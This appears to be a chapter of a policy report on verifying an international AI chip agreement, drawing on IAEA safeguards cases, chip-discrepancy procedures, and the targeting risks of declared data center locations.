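A favorable finding can create a risk if it leads to fewer inspections. Once the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion, it can check some material less often. It lengthened the target interval for spent fuel from three months to a year, reasoning that a state with no secret reprocessing plant can't quickly turn the fuel into a bomb. This saves money and rewards openness, but if the conclusion is wrong, the agency has relaxed its checks on a state that can secretly reprocess the fuel. The argument for fewer checks is even weaker for AI, because a stolen chip needs no further processing.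 An AI body could reward a good record with less paperwork or faster approval of shipments while counting chips as often as before.

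## Discrepancies: honest error or violation

When inspectors' count doesn't match a declaration, someone has to decide whether the state made a mistake or broke the agreement. The IAEA has taken from three months to six years to settle such questions. A state that hid 4,000 H100s could finish a prohibited training run in under a week, so an AI agreement could follow the IAEA's steps but would have to complete them much faster.

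### From mismatch to verdict

The table compares the agency's procedure with the one in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

| Step | Who acts at the IAEA | Who acts under the draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Inspectors and analysts | Inspectors or any party |
| Request for clarification | Agency staff | The party with the concern |
| Explanation or amended declaration | The state | The state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and 5 days to explain |
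| Extra access | Agency staff, or the Director General for a special inspection | The Executive Council, by consensus, with access within 24 hours |
| Referral | The Director General | The party with the concern |
| Finding of a violation | The board, by majority vote | The Executive Council, by consensus |
| Consequences | The board, then the UN Security Council | The Executive Council |

Most mismatches at the IAEA end with a corrected report. According to the agency's safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022), a correction must identify the earlier entry it changes, so the original figure stays on file.

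If an explanation doesn't satisfy inspectors, they can ask to visit. Baker points out that the political bar for such visits is much lower under the Additional Protocol. Inspectors made 183 complementary access visits in 2018, according to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (IAEA, 2019). Special inspections are much rarer. Romania's new government invited one in 1992 to expose work done under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu.

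Politics mainly affects a case once it reaches the IAEA's board of 35 governments. Under the agency's statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the board (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020, *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*). If the board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to correct it and must report the case to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions or authorize force, and any of its five permanent members can veto either.

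The IAEA's board can act without proof that a state is building a bomb if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Diversion includes removing material from peaceful use "for purposes unknown". An AI agreement should copy this standard, because inspectors may never learn what a missing chip was used for.

The draft's consensus rule would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own sites as well as a finding against itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it.

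### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear accountants have a standard test for whether a gap is large enough to worry about. They start with the difference between what a plant's records show and what it actually holds:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The gap is rarely zero because of measurement error, so the plant's operator, the national authority and the IAEA each compare it with the error they expect from the plant's measurements.

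Suppose the error in a plant's plutonium balance has a standard deviation of 2 kg, and an alarm goes off when the apparent loss reaches three times that, or 6 kg. If nothing was stolen, there would be a false alarm about once in 740 balances. But if someone stole 5 kg, the alarm would go off only about 31 percent of the time. Lowering the threshold to 4 kg would raise the chance of detecting that theft to 69 percent, but it would also increase false alarms to about one in 44 balances.

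The test is weak at large plants. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an expected error of 1 percent is 80 kg, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb. The agency therefore also uses cameras and seals, and some plants draw up balances more often.

Even a large discrepancy can have an innocent explanation. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected over about 25 years, about 3 percent of the total. Japan attributed the gap to plutonium lost in waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of how much the spent fuel had contained. The board did not find Japan in non-compliance.

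### Six hundred missing chips

Chip counts need no allowance for measurement error, because inspectors can count chips exactly. If a site declares 50,000 chips and inspectors count 49,400, they can scan every chip to identify the 600 missing serial numbers. If a second count gives the same result, the cause must be a mistake in the records, broken chips that the inspectors didn't see, an unreported sale or transfer, or concealment.

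The operator says the 600 chips failed and are awaiting disposal. Under the draft, broken chips stay on the register, so the operator should be able to show them to inspectors the same day. If it can't, or if inspectors doubt these are the right chips, other evidence can help.

| Evidence | If the chips failed | If someone diverted them |
|---|---|---|
| The chips themselves | In a storeroom, with matching serial numbers | Absent, or replaced by replicas |
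| Error logs | Faults before removal | Normal operation until the last day |
| Position in the hall | Scattered over many servers | Mostly whole servers |
| Dates of removal | Spread over months | Close together |
| Manufacturer's records | Warranty claims and replacement orders | No claims |
| Gate records and video | No unexplained shipments | A truck that no transfer notice explains |
| Later location checks | No signal | A signal from another site |

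The pattern of missing chips would be especially useful. The site has 6,250 servers with eight chips each. If 600 chips failed at random, they would come from about 575 different servers. If inspectors instead find 75 complete servers missing, random failure can't explain the loss. A coolant leak could still have ruined a whole row, but it would leave repair records and wet hardware.

Inspectors can also compare the gap with the normal failure rate, much as nuclear accountants compare theirs with measurement error. At a failure rate of 5 percent a year, the site would lose about 48 chips a week, so a gap of 600 chips would be a backlog of 12 or 13 weeks of unreported failures. At the 0.45 percent found in the small study of data center GPUs, the backlog would be more than two and a half years. If the site has to report failures every week, neither backlog is a good excuse, though the shorter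 one could be due to carelessness.

The manufacturer's records should carry more weight than the operator's because an operator hiding diversion could fake its own error logs. For the manufacturer's records to match, the manufacturer would have to join in the deception or the operator would have to send back 600 chips that really had failed.

### North Korea's plutonium

In May 1992, North Korea gave the IAEA its first inventory of nuclear material. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single run in 1990. Inspectors checked that date using samples they took at the Yongbyon reprocessing plant.

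One form of plutonium decays into americium. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so its quantity shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to several reprocessing runs between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also didn't match the plutonium North Korea had presented as its product. There might have been more plutonium, possibly kilograms more.

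American satellite images showed two places near the plant that seemed to hold undeclared waste. North Korea called them military sites and refused access. On February 9, 1993, Director General Hans Blix formally asked for a special inspection, and the board later gave North Korea a month to comply. North Korea responded on March 12 by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On April 1 the board found it in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against, and referred the case to the Security Council.

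The Council only urged North Korea to cooperate. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze the plant and postponed the inspection. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency's chemical analysis had revealed the discrepancy within months, but no one made North Korea open the two sites.

### South Korea's experiments

South Korea brought its Additional Protocol into force in February 2004. That August it told the IAEA that government scientists had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000, a small part of it to 77 percent. It also acknowledged that scientists had separated less than a gram of plutonium in 1982. It had declared none of this work at the time.

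The confession was only partly spontaneous. Inspectors had found traces of plutonium in samples from the 1990s, and South Korea had restricted their access to its laser laboratory. But after August it gave them access and answered their questions.

On November 26 the board called the failure to report "of serious concern". It noted that the quantities were small and that South Korea had cooperated, and it made no finding of non-compliance. Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the agency's safeguards department at the time, later criticized the board as inconsistent, since in 1992 it had found Romania in non-compliance over about a tenth of a gram of plutonium.

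### Iran's uranium traces

The IAEA asked Iran in 2019 about possible undeclared material and activities at four places. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three of them, Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, according to the IAEA (2025). Iran had cleared the fourth, Lavisan-Shian, so thoroughly that sampling there would have been of little use.

In May 2025 IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The three sites had been part of a structured nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran then kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018, and the agency does not know where it went.

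On June 12 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in a resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, and Iran reportedly responded by announcing a new enrichment plant (UN News, 2025). Iran maintained that it had declared everything, and argued in an official reply, *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, that there was no credible evidence of any proliferation risk.

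Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day. The board had put off its report to the Security Council to give Iran time, and it put the report off again at each of its next four regular meetings. On June 10, 2026, it regretted that Iran had done nothing in a year to remedy its non-compliance (IAEA). On September 9 it voted to report Iran, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and because both have vetoes, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers the Council unlikely to act.

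The dispute is now also about access. In November, Iran told the agency that it couldn't discuss monitoring while President Trump was threatening to attack the country (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026)). The agency doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the 2025 strikes began. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible for the disruption amounts to blaming the victim (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). That argument is partly convincing for the bombed sites, but it doesn't apply to the uranium traces, which inspectors found years before the attacks.

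### What decided the outcomes

| | North Korea | South Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 90 grams declared, possibly kilograms made | Under a gram of plutonium, 0.2 grams of enriched uranium | Unknown |
| Pattern | Several reprocessing runs | A few experiments over two decades | A structured program |
| Candor | Samples contradicted its account | It reported the work, though late | The agency didn't find its answers credible |
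| Access | Refused | Granted after some delay | Granted late, after cleaning at some sites |
| Powerful friends | China | United States | Russia and China |
| Time to a verdict | 11 months from the declaration | 3 months from the report | 6 years from the first questions |
| Verdict | Non-compliance | "Serious concern" | Non-compliance |

The Romanian case shows that size alone doesn't explain the verdicts. Cooperation explains somewhat better what the board did next. Romania confessed and opened its sites, and the board reported the case to the Security Council for information only. The board did the same with Libya in 2004, after Libya gave up a secret weapons program far more serious than South Korea's experiments. North Korea and Iran obstructed inspectors, and the board asked the Council to take up their cases.

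Alliances are harder to rule out, because South Korea was both cooperative and an American ally, and we can't tell from its case which mattered more. Russia and China couldn't stop the board from finding Iran in non-compliance, but they can protect Iran in the Security Council. Under the draft AI agreement, the most powerful states could block the finding itself.

### Tolerance bands and corrections

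An AI agreement could leave small mismatches to routine correction. As with sampling, the limit should be a number of chips, not a percentage. One possible scheme, in H100-equivalents at a single site, is:

- up to 16, the draft's threshold for a covered cluster: the operator corrects the register in its next update
- 17 to 250: the state explains the gap within five days
- more than 250: inspectors get access at once, and the explanation can follow

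A national limit would also be necessary, because 500 sites that were each short by 15 chips would all stay in the lowest band even though 7,500 chips were missing in total. Inspectors should also check whether the errors mostly go in one direction. Typing mistakes and misplaced deliveries produce surpluses as well as shortfalls, so a state whose sites are short quarter after quarter, without broken chips to account for the difference, needs to explain why.

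Corrections within the lowest band should carry no penalty. Each correction should identify the entry it replaces, as in nuclear accounting, and corrections involving chips should also include the serial numbers. Inspectors could then see whether the same operator repeatedly claimed to have found more chips shortly before visits, much as Assad's government kept amending Syria's chemical weapons declaration.

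### How quickly a dispute must end

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state up to ten days to answer a request for clarification. Scher and colleagues halved this to five days for AI and say that even that may be too long. The right deadline depends on how many chips are missing. The times in the table are for H100s running at half their rated 16-bit speed, and 8-bit training would halve them.

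| Missing H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 100 | 234 days |
| 600 | 39 days |
| 1,000 | 23 days |
| 5,000 | 4.7 days |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days |

The draft gives the state five days to explain a discrepancy and allows one more day for access, so the process could take six days even if the Executive Council decided instantly. In that time, about 3,900 H100s could reach the ceiling. If the discrepancy were larger than that, inspectors would have to enter before the state had finished explaining.

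If inspectors count a site every 90 days, 260 missing H100s could finish a training run before anyone noticed. Short deadlines can't make up for the time lost before a gap is found, so the agreement should also have temporary measures that start automatically and imply no guilt. While a large gap remained unresolved, the Technical Body could stop approving chip shipments to the state concerned and count its other sites more often. It would need authority to do this without a vote.

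### Private talks

A joint commission would let the United States and China discuss a discrepancy without accusing each other in public. They could model it on the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1972 to handle questions about their first missile treaties. When American satellites found what looked like extra missile silos in 1973, Soviet officials said they were launch-control centers, and the United States eventually accepted this. The Soviet side complained about shelters that hid American silos during construction, and the Americans later made the shelters smaller.

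The commission also let disputes drag on. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989. An AI commission would need a time limit for resolving disputes, after which unresolved cases would go automatically to the governing body.

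### Lenience or strictness

Most mismatches will probably be honest, as they are in chemical trade reports, and punishing them would discourage corrections. Accusations can also lead states to deny inspectors the access they need. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections after the IAEA's board passed another resolution in November 2025. And since the draft allows parties to attack AI hardware as a last resort, a clerical error that looked like a secret cluster could lead to an attack.

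The argument for strictness is that a state can exploit patience to delay. The United States, Britain, France and Germany argued this in September in a joint statement, published by the UK government as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They listed each meeting at which the board had waited and said that waiting had not improved Iran's cooperation. A state could finish a training run in far less time than Iran had. Uneven leniency also does damage, because a state under suspicion can point to South Korea and ask why the rules were softer for an American ally.

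An agreement could be strict about access but not penalize a state for a wrong number it corrected promptly. Refusing to open a storeroom, missing a deadline or cleaning out a site before inspectors arrived would each be a violation, regardless of what had happened to the chips. Inspectors could establish any of these violations within days, while the board needed six years to reach a verdict on Iran's uranium traces.

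## Declared locations as targets for attack

Declaring the addresses and capacities of a country's AI data centers can help a rival choose which ones to bomb, hack or infiltrate. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* notes that frontier AI sites draw hundreds of megawatts at fixed, known addresses, so an adversary can "locate, measure, and degrade" a country's AI capability. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes such sites as tempting targets for Chinese and Russian sabotage. A government worried about such attacks may refuse to declare its data centers, or leave out the ones it values most.

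### The Gulf in 2026

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the strikes damaged the buildings, cut power and set off fire suppression systems, whose water caused further damage. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

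A month later another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, and Iran then declared 18 large technology companies legitimate military targets, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that Amazon's sites in both countries were still offline from war damage in mid-September. Some customers had permanently lost their data (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026).

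Iran found these sites even though no treaty had required anyone to declare them and Amazon doesn't publish the addresses of its data centers. Keeping the addresses of large commercial sites off a treaty list would therefore offer little protection.

### What a list would add

Epoch AI's public map already covers an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Publishing a complete declaration would reveal the rest to everyone. Major intelligence agencies would learn much less from it, since Scher and colleagues think these agencies probably already know where the large AI data centers are.

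Other entries would be more useful to an attacker.

| Entry in the declaration | What outsiders can often see already | What an attacker would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Address of a large site | Cooling equipment, substations, permits | Very little |
| Address of a site below about 10 MW | An ordinary-looking building | That it holds AI chips |
| Number and type of chips | A rough estimate from the power supply | Which sites matter most |
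| Power feeds | Outdoor transformers, generators and overhead lines | Buried cables, and which halls each feed supplies |
| Cooling layout | Chillers and towers | Indoor pumps, pipes and spare capacity |
| Plan of an underground site | Entrances and vents | Depth and position of the halls |

Small sites are poor individual targets, because an attacker would have to hit 100 sites with 1,000 chips each to destroy as much computing power as one site with 100,000 chips. But a country that lost its large sites would fall back on its small ones, and a full list would let an attacker target those too.

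Site plans are a bigger concern. Brookings points out that disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline, so an attacker who knows the layout may not need to destroy the building. Much of this equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it, so a site plan would be most useful against a buried site or to a saboteur looking for a pump or cable that has no backup.

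The American attack on Fordow, Iran's underground enrichment plant, shows how much such details can matter. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said after the June 2025 strike that an American officer had studied the plant since 2009, including its ventilation shafts and its electrical and environmental systems. The bombers aimed at the shafts. The officer worked from intelligence, including observation of the construction, so a determined government may learn a lot about a buried site without a declaration. But his work took more than 15 years, and a declared plan could have shortened it.

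The verification body could do its work without the most dangerous details. To compare a site's chips with its cooling, inspectors need to know that the equipment can remove, for example, 100 MW of heat, but not who made the pump controllers, which would help an attacker write malware for them. Inspectors could also read the full plan on site without taking a copy.

### Iran's accusations against the inspectors

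Iran has made several accusations against the IAEA over the strikes of June 2025, and they are easy to confuse:

- Documents that Iran cites allege that Director General Rafael Grossi gave Israeli intelligence the locations and details of Iran's nuclear research, according to Fair Observer.
- Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi accused Grossi of something different, helping to bring about the IAEA board's resolution against Iran and so facilitating the attacks (Iran International's *Iran accuses IAEA chief of enabling strikes on nuclear sites* (2025)).
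- Iran also protested that Grossi had discussed the coordinates of its facilities in interviews after the war (IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi’s Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information*).

There is no public proof that Israel or the United States used inspectors' data to choose targets when they attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but they did hit places that inspectors knew well. The IAEA reported strikes on two centrifuge workshops it had monitored under the 2015 nuclear deal, and later confirmed American attacks on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan (IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (5)* (2025)). But Natanz had been public knowledge since 2002 and Fordow since 2009. Israel also had extensive intelligence of its own, including an archive of nuclear documents it stole from Tehran in 2018.

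Iraq provides better evidence of misuse. In early 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used a UN commission's weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The military analyst William Arkin argued that information from the inspections had also helped the United States choose targets for its bombing campaign of December 1998. The commission's inspectors never returned to Iraq.

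Even a false accusation can do harm. Araghchi called the Iranian parliament's vote to suspend cooperation with the IAEA a direct result of Grossi's actions. Iran has since kept the exact location of its new enrichment plant at Isfahan from the agency. It had other reasons to do so, but a state that thought declaring a site would get it bombed would probably do the same.

### Does exposure invite attack or prevent it?

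India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear sites under a bilateral agreement. Critics have argued that exposing the sites invites attack. Julian Spencer-Churchill, a political scientist at Concordia University, told the researcher Nasir Mehmood that an aggressor could use the lists for a surprise attack if it saw a brief chance to win. Mehmood replies in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (2024) that such an attack would work only if the lists were complete, precise and unavailable elsewhere, and if the attacker could destroy everything on them before the other side retaliated.

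A country can be tempted to strike an enemy's missile silos first because destroying them removes the enemy's means of retaliation. A country that loses its data centers still has its missiles, and its attacker's data centers are just as exposed. That should restrain two countries with similar amounts to lose. A country far behind in AI would lose less from such an exchange and might find it attractive.

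Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that exposure to attack keeps rivals in check, because neither side gains much by racing ahead if the other can wreck its project. They expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, starting with covert interference, then moving on to cyberattacks and, if those fail, bombing data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

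Scher and colleagues rely on a similar threat to discourage "breakout", in which a state openly tries to build superintelligence before anyone can stop it. They see an advantage in gathering chips into declared facilities, where other states could more easily watch and disable them, since a state that expects its attempt to fail has less reason to make it.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected in 2025 that deterrence by sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state that sabotages AI projects has to strike first, based on its own judgment of its rival's progress. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers the same year that this judgment is likely to be poor. A government that watches chips and data centers could miss a breakthrough in algorithms, or mistake harmless work for a bid for dominance and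 start a war.

Declarations and inspections would reduce the risk of a mistaken attack, because inspectors could report what the declared chips were doing. They would do less to stop secret cheating, since a state would presumably cheat at a site it hadn't declared.

For the threat to work, an attack must also come before the training run passes the limit. 100,000 H100s at half speed would pass a limit of 10^24 FLOP in about six hours, which is too little time for any government to detect a breach, debate it and attack. The same chips would need about 234 days to reach the higher limit of 10^27 FLOP that Aguirre and Miotti and colleagues prefer. An attack could therefore stop a very large training run, but would come too late to stop one that only just exceeded the lower limit.

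An exposed site could reduce the risk of attack in one crisis and raise it in another. While both governments think they have time, the threat of sabotage gives them a reason to hold back. But if one believes its rival is weeks from a decisive lead, then under the theory of Hendrycks and colleagues it should attack. An attack would depend far more on what each side believes about the other's progress than on whether it learned the site's location from a treaty declaration.

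### Confidential and approximate locations

START I's coordinates and site diagrams stayed classified because the Soviet Union wanted to keep its locations from the public. The United States normally treated such information about its own sites as unclassified, according to FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements*. The US Senate received copies.

Under the treaty, each side also gave most coordinates only to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, or roughly a nautical mile, because Soviet negotiators feared that more precise figures would have military value. If two similar sites were too close together to tell apart, the other side could ask for clarification or better coordinates (FAS).

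An AI agreement could easily keep its declarations secret too, but this would protect sites mainly from third parties such as terrorists or Iran. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each see everything the other declared. Secrecy would also prevent journalists and independent researchers from comparing the official list with satellite images and pointing out what was missing.

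Approximate locations would also keep some information from the rival. India and Pakistan appear to use them. Mehmood estimates from the 1999 lists, the only public ones, that each entry places a site within a circle with a radius of 3 to 6 kilometers. The larger circle covers about 113 square kilometers, three-quarters of the area of Washington, DC. For some sensitive sites, the two governments give only the coordinates of a nearby town.

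Declaring a circle instead of an exact location hides a data center only if the circle contains other buildings that look similar. A site with 1,000 chips could be hard to find in a city. A 300 MW campus would stand out in any circle, especially if the declaration also gave its capacity. Approximate locations would therefore protect the small and military sites that a declaration exposes most, but not the giant sites, which an attacker could find anyway.

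The verification body would still need the exact address to inspect a site. It could pick an entry and receive the address on the day of the visit, but the government would have to commit to that address beforehand, for instance with a sealed cryptographic declaration. Otherwise, the government could wait to see which entry inspectors picked before deciding which building to show them. Analysts also could not check those sites against satellite images before a visit.

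### A promise not to attack

India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear sites and promise not to attack the sites listed. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor raised fears of similar strikes in South Asia. In 1983, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would bomb India's nuclear sites in Mumbai if India bombed Pakistan's. The two governments signed the agreement in December 1988, and it took effect in January 1991. It bans any action "aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations, and requires both sides to exchange the installations' locations every January 1.

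India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every year since 1992 under a 1988 agreement. The 35th consecutive exchange took place on January 1, 2026 (News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026)), although relations had been frozen since four days of fighting the previous May (RNA Media's *India, Pakistan Exchange Nuclear Installations List Under 1988 Pact Despite Frozen Ties* (2026)). Mehmood, writing before that fighting, found that neither country had ever attacked the other's nuclear sites. During the fighting, rumors spread that India had hit a suspected nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills. India denied it, and the IAEA said there had been no radiation release.

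The promise may have contributed little to this record, since both countries have nuclear weapons and good reason to fear retaliation. Toby Dalton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, considers the lists largely symbolic now that satellites can find the sites. If he is right, the lists are also of little use to an attacker. Mehmood sees practical benefits, such as spending less on air defenses around the sites. The two militaries presumably also enter the coordinates in their weapons systems as places not to hit.

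The lists India and Pakistan exchange are poor evidence that states would make complete declarations in return for a promise not to attack the declared sites. According to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, the agreement has no compliance measures, and each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete. Mehmood reads the agreement to mean that either government may leave out any site it wants to keep secret.

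An AI agreement could give states a reason to declare more of their computing clusters by protecting only declared sites from attack. Inspectors would have to confirm what each site was used for, or an army could protect a command center by declaring it a data center.

A promise not to attack declared sites would conflict with the draft by Scher and colleagues, which allows attacks on AI hardware as a last resort. One solution is for the promise to protect a site only while the state lets inspectors in and obeys the training limits. The state would still have to trust its rivals not to invent a violation. Requiring the verification body to confirm a violation before any attack would help, but confirmation could take longer than a prohibited training run.

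A promise not to attack declared sites should also cover cyberattacks and attacks on the power plants and substations that supply those sites. Mehmood recommends a separate ban on cyberattacks for India and Pakistan, whose agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities doesn't mention them. A promise between the United States and China would not bind Iran, so it would not have protected Amazon's sites in the Gulf.

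### Where to put the sites

Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Scher and colleagues considered a rule requiring this but left it out, because many data centers are already near cities and others could probably shut them down without much collateral damage. New construction is partly moving away from cities even without a rule. The Modern War Institute reports that 67 percent of planned American facilities are in rural areas, where energy is cheaper. However, a government may be more willing to bomb a remote data center than one beside a suburb.

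A rule against mixing military and commercial computing would be more useful. Defense.info argues that once a site contributes meaningfully to military activity, the commercial work there is exposed to attack too. Iran gave a similar reason for attacking Amazon in Bahrain. Under such a rule, armed forces would have to pay for their own buildings, and a rival could tell which buildings were military. Governments could limit what the rival learns by declaring military chips only as a national total.

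A data center's risk of attack depends on its country as well as its distance from a city. The Modern War Institute expects most American and Chinese data centers to remain in their own countries, where only the most aggressive adversary would strike them. Brookings warns that no agreement with a host government can guarantee the physical safety of sites abroad.

Gathering chips into fewer places, as the draft requires, makes each one a more valuable target. If a country merged 1,000 equal sites into 50, one successful strike would destroy 2 percent of its chips instead of 0.1 percent. Owners could respond with reinforced buildings, underground halls, jammers and air defenses, but Brookings cautions that these are expensive and may not stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply. These defenses would also weaken the threat of attack that Scher and colleagues rely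 on to prevent breakout. A state that buried its largest cluster might only be protecting it from drones, but its rivals could reasonably suspect that it was preparing to break the agreement.

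## What a declaration is worth when it cannot be checked

States could exchange lists of AI chips long before they agree on inspections. At first nobody could tell a true list from a false one, because a state that lied competently would submit the same kind of document as an honest state. The case for exchanging lists anyway depends on the chance that later evidence will expose false ones.

### A claim that evidence can contradict

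A declaration that cannot be checked when it is made can still be proved false later. Suppose a government keeps 20,000 AI chips in a warehouse and has signed a register that lists no chips at that address. A defector, a leaked invoice, or a customs file with the serial numbers and delivery address could prove the register false. If the government had never declared anything, it could respond to the discovery of the chips by saying that nobody asked, or by arguing about what counts as a cluster.

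An official also has to sign the register, and may later have to answer for its figures, which is a reason to ask where they came from. The government then has to count what it has. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) describes the same benefit in biology, where collecting information for a declaration lets a government check that it knows about all the relevant work under its control, and brings together ministries that don't routinely talk to each other.

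### When a lie pays

A government that weighs costs and benefits will not lie if

chance of exposure × cost of exposure > gain from the lie

If the chance of exposure is q each year, the chance of exposure within n years is 1 − (1 − q)^n. At 10 percent a year, the chance within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. To deter the lie, the loss from exposure then has to be about 2.4 times the gain from lying.

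| Chance of exposure per year | Years | Total chance | Cost needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 10 |
| 10% | 5 | 41% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 10 | 65% | 1.5 |
| 2% | 5 | 10% | 10 |
| 30% | 5 | 83% | 1.2 |

A signed declaration mainly makes getting caught more damaging, since the government is caught lying as well as hiding chips. The chance of exposure depends more on how many people know. If 500 people know about a hidden site, and each has a one in 5,000 chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them reports it that year is just under 10 percent. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but say the programs' effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

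The argument fails when the gain comes quickly. A thousand hidden H100s could reach the training ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft in about 23 days. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent a year, the chance during those 23 days is about 0.7 percent. Punishment may still follow years later, but by then the model will already exist and the officials responsible may have retired.

The threat of exposure also fails to deter lying when the penalty is small. If the penalty is only twice the gain, a government with a 41 percent chance of being caught still expects to gain more than it loses. A government may also expect to escape punishment, because it holds a veto or because its secret project would give it a decisive military lead. If it sees an even chance of escaping, the expected penalty halves, and at the same 41 percent chance of exposure the penalty has to be almost five times the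 gain to deter it.

### Germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated its final wording and dropped the on-site verification that an earlier British draft had included, according to CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland. In 1986 the members agreed instead to exchange yearly reports called confidence-building measures. The forms now cover laboratories, biodefense programs, unusual outbreaks, vaccine plants, national laws and past weapons programs, though a state with nothing to report can just tick a box.

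Shearer, Potter and colleagues report in *BWC confidence-building measures* that fewer than half the members of the Biological Weapons Convention filed returns in any year before 2021. CBW Events counted 113 returns in 2024, and the convention had 189 members by 2025. The quality of the returns is a bigger problem than the number filed. Nobody at the convention has the job of analyzing them, and Shearer and colleagues found it unclear whether governments use them. Only 31 of the 104 returns for 2023 were public, and a scientist who could contradict a false return can hardly do so without being able to read it.

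The Soviet Union filed returns from 1987 and admitted no weapons work in them. It was running a secret biological weapons program that employed roughly 65,000 people, according to Tucker and Vogel (2000). About 50 of the program's facilities belonged to Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical organization. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

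Russia admitted in 1992 that it had broken the ban on germ weapons. Deputy Foreign Minister Grigory Berdennikov said that banned activities had continued until March of that year, The Independent reported in *Russia broke germ weapons ban*. Russia also described the program in its declaration for that year, on the new form for past programs. American officials judged this account incomplete and misleading in places.

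The Soviet case is discouraging for anyone who relies on insiders. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) dates the program's modern phase to about 1972, so 17 years passed before Pasechnik defected. If 65,000 people had worked in the program throughout, that would be one such defection in about 1.1 million person-years. At that rate, a secret data center with a staff of 500 could be expected to operate for some 2,000 years before a defector exposed it. The comparison is too pessimistic, because the program was smaller at first, most employees knew only their own part of it, and few Soviet citizens could leave the country. But an estimate of one chance in 5,000 per person may still be far too optimistic for a closed state.

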